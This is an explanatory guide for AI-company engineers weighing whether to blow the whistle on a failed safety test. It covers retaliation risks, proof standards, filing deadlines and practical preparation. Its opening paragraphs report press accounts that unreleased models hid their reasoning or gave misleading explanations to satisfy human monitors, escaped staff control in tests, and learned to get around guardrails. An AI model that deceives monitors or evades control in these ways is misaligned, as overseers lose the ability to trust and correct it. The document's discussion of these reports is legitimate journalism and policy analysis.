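The news site Axios cited more than two dozen sources in a report on unreleased models at OpenAI and Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* describes models that hid how they reached their answers or gave misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors, and tests in which staff could not keep systems under control. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* adds that training by reward can teach models to get around their guardrails. Some sources thought the companies could fix the problems,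 while others wanted them to stop training new models, according to Business Today's *'Stop training new models'*. Several employees also feared that executives had lost touch with the risks and would put profit first, according to Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed*.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that it might hold back even at a cost. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved "to hear directly from these employees", which is difficult while they remain anonymous. Anthropic's shares fell below their initial offering price before trading opened that day, but there is no evidence that the article caused this.

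So many sources make the report harder to dismiss as one person's grievance, and make it harder for a company to identify a single leaker. But readers can't tell which model failed which test, or how many sources saw the failures themselves. The sources risked an investigation like the one at OpenAI two months earlier, and any who revealed confidential results probably had no whistleblower protection.

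### Publicity or restraint in version B

Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, wants more AI staff to object loudly, and sometimes to quit and speak publicly. He argues that events often move too fast for governments, and that companies fear losing talented employees who decide they are working for the wrong side. He says Anthropic promised to rewrite part of a draft federal bill after a leaked copy drew heavy criticism. This example supports his case only partly because, by his account, the company offered to let states regulate matters such as evaluators and kill switches, but not to let them halt training.

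Going public can also draw attention to a danger that no law forbids. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that catastrophic risks may emerge while a company is still using a model internally, where only its staff can see them. If everyone with authority either cannot act or has chosen not to, a whistleblower who tells only them is accepting the risk.

The first reason for restraint is that the engineer may be wrong. They may not know about a later test or a new safeguard, and a correction won't reach everyone who read the accusation. Dangerous people can also learn which model to try from a story about a biological weapons test. Such a story may help delay the model if it appears before release, but after release it may draw those people to the model, especially if it includes a prompt or explains how to get around the filter.

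A warning may also attract little attention without concrete evidence. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* expressed sympathy for insiders who warn of harms that haven't happened yet, but described the AI safety argument as tedious while the visible harms were minor. Models have since broken into real companies, which makes such warnings more credible, but reporters still need evidence they can check.

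The best approach depends on what the public already knows. If the company's safety report discloses the failed test, the engineer can make a strong argument without leaking documents as Haugen did, because the company has already published the central fact. The engineer could first send the full concern to California's attorney general, then write an article that quotes page 14 of the report, explains in general terms why filters fail, and asks the company to delay. The article should not describe the afternoon spent getting around this particular filter. Once the model is on sale, independent researchers can test the filter themselves. The engineer could still lose their job over the article, so they should get legal advice before publishing it.

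If the failed test result is secret, the engineer should be much more reluctant to disclose it to the press or the public. The case of Boeing's auditors shows that a press disclosure can give an employer a lawful reason to dismiss someone who has also made protected reports. This risk matters most if the model failed a biological weapons test, because SB 53 then probably protects the engineer, who could lose that protection by going to the press. After a failed cyberattack test, the engineer may have little protection to lose, but the company could still sue for breach of contract or for revealing a trade secret.

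Revealing the secret result is easiest to defend when the possible harm is grave, the evidence is first-hand, the release is close, and nobody with power over the release will act. Even then, the engineer should disclose only the danger and the release date, not the prompts or the method. American law would probably not protect the engineer, who would be making a moral choice and accepting the legal consequences.

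## Retaliation: what it costs and how it is proved

Whistleblower laws rarely stop a company from firing someone, but they give that person a claim afterwards, which a court may take years to decide. Before reporting, the engineer should therefore know how the company could retaliate, what they could lose as a result, and what they would have to prove.

### What retaliation looks like at an AI company

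A dismissed employee usually also loses any shares that haven't vested by the last day of work. Many option plans give former employees only about 90 days to buy the shares they have earned a right to, which can take a lot of cash, and some plans cancel that right if the company fires someone for misconduct. Kokotajlo risked his equity by refusing to sign a contract, but an engineer can lose equity just by being dismissed a week before it vests.

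A company can also threaten to sue over a confidentiality agreement or a trade secret. California lets defendants ask a judge to dismiss a lawsuit early if it targets certain speech or reports to the government.

Some whistleblowers fear blacklisting more than dismissal because it can keep them out of the whole field. A specialist said this in an interview for *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The fear is reasonable in AI, a small industry where people know each other. California makes it a crime to keep a former employee out of a job through misrepresentation, but a private phone call between two executives is hard to prove. Blacklisting is not inevitable, though. AIWI reports that two former OpenAI employees who signed the Right to Warn letter now work at Anthropic, and that a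 third signatory still leads a team at Google DeepMind.

Dismissal is most urgent for someone on a work visa. An engineer with an H-1B, a common visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after the job ends, or until their authorised stay ends if that is sooner, to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the country. Under California law, an employer who threatens to report a worker's immigration status because the worker used their Labor Code rights is retaliating, but winning that claim doesn't extend the visa.

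### Where the cost figures come from

AIWI tells AI insiders that legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000, and that whistleblowers' annual income is 7 to 10% lower on average. Both figures are less well supported than they seem.

For the legal fees, AIWI cites an article with the same title as Fedweek's *Financial, Health and Other Costs of Whistleblowing Cited, Even When Settling*. The Fedweek article describes a GAO survey of 21 Department of Veterans Affairs employees who had settled retaliation complaints. One of them wrote, "I had spent $20,000 in legal fees and lost my home". Government Executive (2025) also attributes this remark to a single respondent. The Fedweek article gives no range and does not mention $200,000.

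AIWI's range may still be realistic for a case that settles, but a trial can cost far more. In *Murray v. UBS Securities*, a banking case that also matters for the rules of proof, the trial judge awarded the employee about $1.77 million in legal fees. The engineer should ask a lawyer for separate estimates for a settlement, a hearing and a trial.

The income figure comes from *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, a study of people who had sued under the False Claims Act, the law against defrauding the government. It compared these whistleblowers with people of the same sex and similar age who had held similar jobs at the same company. The whistleblowers' income was 7.3 to 8.6% lower one, five and ten years after they sued, or $5,500 to $6,500 a year. AIWI's upper figure of 10% doesn't appear in these results.

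Dey and colleagues estimated each person's income from the median income of their neighbourhood, so someone who lost half their salary but stayed in the same house would show little or no loss. They found that the costs fell mainly on rank-and-file employees, while middle and senior managers did not appear to lose much.

These results are a poor basis for predicting an AI engineer's losses. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) covers lawsuits from 1994–2012, brought by people who could expect about $140,000 on average for reporting fraud. SB 53 offers no such payment. An AI engineer may also have much more equity to lose than these employees did, but may find another well-paid job more easily. The career results are more encouraging. Among 89 whistleblowers with profiles on a professional networking site, the average person found new work in about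 a year, and 52% moved to a job at least as good as the old one. However, 35% changed industry, which could be a serious loss to someone who wants to work on AI safety.

Whistleblowing can do more harm than the average income loss suggests. *Whistle-Blowers' Experiences in Fraud Litigation against Pharmaceutical Companies* (Kesselheim, Studdert and Mello, 2010) reports on interviews with 26 people whose cases had taken an average of 4.9 years. Thirteen reported stress-related health problems. At least eight of the 22 company insiders described devastating financial consequences, and only two of the 22 still worked in the drug industry. Yet 22 of the 26 people interviewed felt that what they had done was important.

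### How often employers retaliate

Estimates of retaliation vary widely, mainly because researchers have studied different groups. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) uses a random sample from public lists of notable whistleblowers. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, by the watchdog group POGO, cites government surveys of federal workers about their own experience.

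| Source | People covered | Retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| POGO | Federal workers in 2010 who felt their employer had identified them as the source of a report | About one-third perceived threats or reprisals |
| Beri and Baker | 30 well-known whistleblowers, 1978–2020 | 57–67% suffered retaliation, including 20–30% whose employers unjustly fired them |
| Dey and colleagues | Employees who filed fraud lawsuits, 1994–2012 | About 79%, by their own account; more than a third lost their jobs |
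| Kesselheim and colleagues | 22 insiders in drug fraud cases settled in 2001–2009 | 82% reported pressure from the company |

Beri and Baker found that whistleblowing harmed the careers of 43–57% of whistleblowers and helped the careers of 17–30%. They give ranges because their sources did not always show what had happened.

The higher figures come from people who sued or became famous. Someone whose manager thanks them and fixes the problem rarely does either, so researchers don't hear about them. Suppose 100 engineers each report a false test result. In 90 cases, managers correct the result and punish no one. The other ten engineers go public, and their companies punish six of them. A study of public cases would find a retaliation rate of 60%, when the true rate was 6%.

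The bias can also hide failures. Drug and Device Law Blog's *New England Journal of Medicine Strays* (2010) complained that Kesselheim and colleagues had interviewed no unsuccessful whistleblowers. All 26 people interviewed had received money, with a median of $3 million. People who lost their cases, gave up after a threat or signed a confidential settlement may have done much worse. The engineer can't use any of these studies to estimate the chance of retaliation after an internal report, but they show that it is common enough to plan for.

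### What AIWI's collection adds

AIWI's *AI and Tech Whistleblowers Stories* covers six named people and 16 anonymous accounts, chosen from more than 70 cases. The named people fared very differently. AIWI reports that three of them founded organisations, while Shane Jones still works at Microsoft. Timnit Gebru lost her position at Google in a dispute over a research paper on the risks of language models. AIWI says Google pushed her out, but Google said it had accepted her resignation. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but was still unemployed when AIWI published its account in 2026.

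Krupski's case shows that winning in court may not restore a career. AIWI found that all six cases led to some change or public scrutiny at the company, but cases with no visible effect are less likely to become known, so this doesn't mean that reports usually work. One AIWI summary says all of these people tried internal channels first, while the collection itself says most did and lists only external channels for Kokotajlo and Frances Haugen.

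The 16 anonymous accounts come from press reports published between March 2025 and February 2026. Seven concern OpenAI and six xAI, although AIWI's summary counts six and five. The accounts describe shorter safety tests, small safety teams and child-safety failures, among other problems. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* credits some of them with prompting investigations or policy changes, such as Meta's revision of its rules on how chatbots may talk to children.

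Readers can learn little about retaliation from these accounts, because they usually can't find out what later happened to an unnamed source. Some aren't whistleblower cases in the usual sense. One describes subpoenas that OpenAI sent to non-profit critics, and another draws on a book based on more than 250 interviews. AIWI didn't ask the companies to confirm the accounts.

### What the engineer has to prove

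Suppose the company fires the engineer in version A after the internal report of 20 November. Under section 1102.5, the engineer must first show that the report was a protected disclosure and that the company did something harmful in response. Dismissal clearly counts as harmful.

The engineer then needs evidence that the company knew about the report, or at least believed the engineer had made one or might make one. The email to the manager is good evidence. If a vice president who never saw the email made the decision, the engineer can try to show that the manager recommended the dismissal because of the email.

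Timing helps to show that the report led to the dismissal. Since 2024, California Labor Code section 98.6 has created a presumption of retaliation if an employer punishes someone within 90 days of certain protected acts, including whistleblowing under section 1102.5. For a report made on 20 November 2026, the 90 days end on 18 February 2027. The employer can rebut the presumption, and a dismissal after the 90 days can still be retaliation. Other useful evidence includes a sudden bad review, a manager's angry message, and colleagues who kept their jobs after making the mistake cited for the dismissal.

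A dismissal can be retaliation even if the report wasn't the only reason for it. In *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022), Wallen Lawson said his supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in shades nobody had ordered, so that the company wouldn't have to buy it back from a shop. Lawson complained, and PPG later fired him, citing poor performance. A federal judge ruled against him because he hadn't shown that this reason was a pretext (a false excuse).

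The California Supreme Court decided that section 1102.5 claims don't require this. Employees only have to show that their whistleblowing was more likely than not a "contributing factor" in the employer's action against them. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway for legitimate, independent reasons. SB 53 uses the same test.

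If the engineer did miss two deadlines, they could still win under *Lawson* by showing that the report also influenced the decision. The company would then need strong evidence that it would have fired them for the deadlines alone. That would be hard to prove if three colleagues had missed the same deadlines and received only a warning, but much easier if the company had started the dismissal process in October.

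*Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024) applied similar reasoning to the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Trevor Murray, who wrote research reports for UBS's clients, told his supervisor that traders were pressing him to skew the reports. The bank fired him soon afterwards, despite a strong performance review, and said it was cutting jobs. The US Supreme Court unanimously held that he only had to show that his complaint contributed to the firing, not that the bank acted with "retaliatory intent", such as a manager's wish for revenge.

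Murray's victory did not end his case. A jury had awarded him about $900,000 in 2017, but in 2025, 13 years after the bank fired him, an appeals court ordered a new trial because of other wording in the jury's instructions.

Under the EU directive, once whistleblowers show that they made a report and suffered harm, the employer must prove it had a justified reason for the action that caused the harm. In Britain, an unfair dismissal claim succeeds only if the disclosure was the main reason for the dismissal, so a second, genuine reason can weaken the claim more than it would in California.

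### The OpenAI dismissal of January 2026

According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks after she objected to the risky launch of an "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raised child-safety concerns. OpenAI said it had dismissed her for sexual discrimination against a male employee and that her departure had nothing to do with the issues she had raised. She denies the allegation.

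Sayidali and colleagues present the case as part of a pattern of AI companies silencing insiders. The timing fits that explanation, but a company has a duty to act on discrimination complaints, even against someone who recently raised safety concerns.

If she sued under section 1102.5, she could probably show that OpenAI knew about her objections, since its statement refers to issues she had raised. It might be harder to show that they were protected disclosures. Arguing against a lawful product is ordinary dissent, but her child-safety concerns could qualify if she reasonably believed that the launch would break a law. If she also showed that her objections contributed to the dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove that it would have fired her for the alleged discrimination alone.

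The answer would depend on evidence that outsiders don't have. Her case would be stronger if the male employee complained only after she had opposed the launch, or if executives had punished similar conduct by others less severely. It would be weaker if an investigator who knew nothing about her objections had reached the same conclusion. The three researchers whom OpenAI fired in October 2026 face a similar difficulty, because the company says they broke its rules on sensitive information.

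An employee can't prevent a false accusation but can avoid giving the company a real reason to dismiss them. The engineer should keep meeting deadlines, follow the rules on documents and devices, and stay civil to colleagues, especially after making a report.

### Deadlines

The time limit for a claim depends on the statute. In the table, the company tells the engineer on Monday 14 December 2026 that the job will end on 31 December. The deadlines are counted from the day of the notice, which is the safest approach.

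| Law | Time limit | Last date in this example |
|---|---|---|
| Sarbanes-Oxley | 180 days to complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) | 12 June 2027 |
| California section 1102.5 | Generally three years to sue; one year to complain to the state's Labor Commissioner | 14 December 2029; 14 December 2027 |
| SB 53 | No limit of its own; probably three years to sue | 14 December 2029 |
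| New York section 740 | Two years to sue | 14 December 2028 |
| Dodd-Frank | Six years from the retaliation, or three years from learning the key facts | 14 December 2029, to be safe |

The Sarbanes-Oxley deadline is the easiest to miss. It would apply if the company were publicly traded and the report concerned fraud on shareholders. The 180th day after the notice is a Saturday, so the engineer should file by Friday 11 June. Someone who counted from the last day of work would get 29 June, which is 17 days too late. An internal appeal against the dismissal generally doesn't extend the deadline.

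Some related California claims have shorter filing deadlines than the main lawsuit. The deadline is two years for a claim that the dismissal violated public policy, and it may be one year for a claim for the $10,000 penalty under section 1102.5.

In Britain, employees have traditionally had three months less a day to start a tribunal claim. The Employment Rights Act 2025 extends this to six months, but the shorter limit is safer for the engineer in London unless a lawyer confirms that the change applies. A fired whistleblower there can ask a tribunal to order continued pay until the full hearing, but must apply within seven days of the job ending. The engineer in Dublin has 21 days for a similar application and normally six months for the main claim.

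### Remedies and arbitration

An employee who wins under Sarbanes-Oxley can get the job back, along with lost pay, interest and legal fees. Dodd-Frank doubles the lost pay, as Outten & Golden explains. If the engineer earned $300,000 a year and was out of work for one year, the award for lost pay would be $600,000 instead of $300,000, before interest. Under Section 1102.5, an employee can recover lost pay, compensation for distress and legal fees. SB 53 also lets a covered employee ask a court for a temporary order, for example to halt a dismissal before the trial.

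Many people don't want their old job back, and a small safety team may be an unpleasant place to return to after a lawsuit. Lost equity is hard to value when the company's shares don't trade publicly. The engineer should keep a record of job applications, because a court can reduce compensation for someone who didn't make a reasonable effort to find work.

An agency that accepts a whistleblower's report may not help if the employer retaliates. GAO found that OSHA investigates retaliation and provides relief to employees. The SEC investigates it but didn't report providing such relief, and the FTC did neither.

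An arbitration clause can move a retaliation claim from a public court to a private hearing. The arbitrator may decide faster, but there is no jury, little chance of appeal, and often no public record to warn other employees. Sarbanes-Oxley claims are exempt from clauses signed before the dispute, but Dodd-Frank claims are not. Claims under California law usually aren't exempt either, although state courts can reject an unfair clause, such as one that makes the employee pay the arbitrator's fees. Some contracts let new employees opt out within a short period, often 30 days.

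The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act would let whistleblowers take their claims to court despite such a clause. Until Congress passes it, the engineer should ask a lawyer which claims the clause covers. A clause about disputes with the employer doesn't stop anyone from reporting a violation to the government.

### What to settle beforehand

**Savings.** The networking-site profiles suggest planning for about a year without a salary, though someone with rare skills may need less. The engineer should make a monthly budget that doesn't count on unvested shares, an award, a settlement or a defence fund, and check what buying vested options would cost.

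**Health insurance.** A federal law, COBRA, usually lets people who lose a job keep the employer's health plan for up to 18 months. They may have to pay the full premium plus a 2% fee, and they normally have 60 days to sign up. An employer can refuse if it fired the person for "gross misconduct", so the engineer may also want to get a price from California's public insurance marketplace. Keeping coverage matters most if a partner or child is in the middle of treatment.

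**Immigration.** Someone on a visa should see their own immigration lawyer before reporting, because the lawyer who handles their visa may also represent the company. They should ask how long they could stay after a dismissal, whether a green card application could continue, and whether they could prepare another visa application now. Family members whose status depends on theirs need the same advice.

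**Personal support.** *How to Stay Healthy and Well*, a first-person guide by a co-founder of More Light, a support group for AI insiders, recommends relying on old friends and seeing a licensed therapist instead of a coach, because therapists have a legal duty of confidentiality. This is sensible, though a company may be able to demand some therapy records if the engineer sues for emotional distress. The writer isn't a lawyer, and nobody has independently confirmed the guide's account of threats from an AI company. The guide also suggests giving friends encrypted copies of sensitive information, which could breach a confidentiality agreement and expose those friends to legal demands. The engineer can tell a partner or close friend that work may become difficult, without revealing the test result.

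If the company fires the engineer, it may offer severance pay in return for giving up any legal claims. The engineer should have a lawyer read the offer before signing, even if the money would solve an immediate problem. A retaliation claim may be worth more than the severance, and the engineer usually can't get it back after signing.
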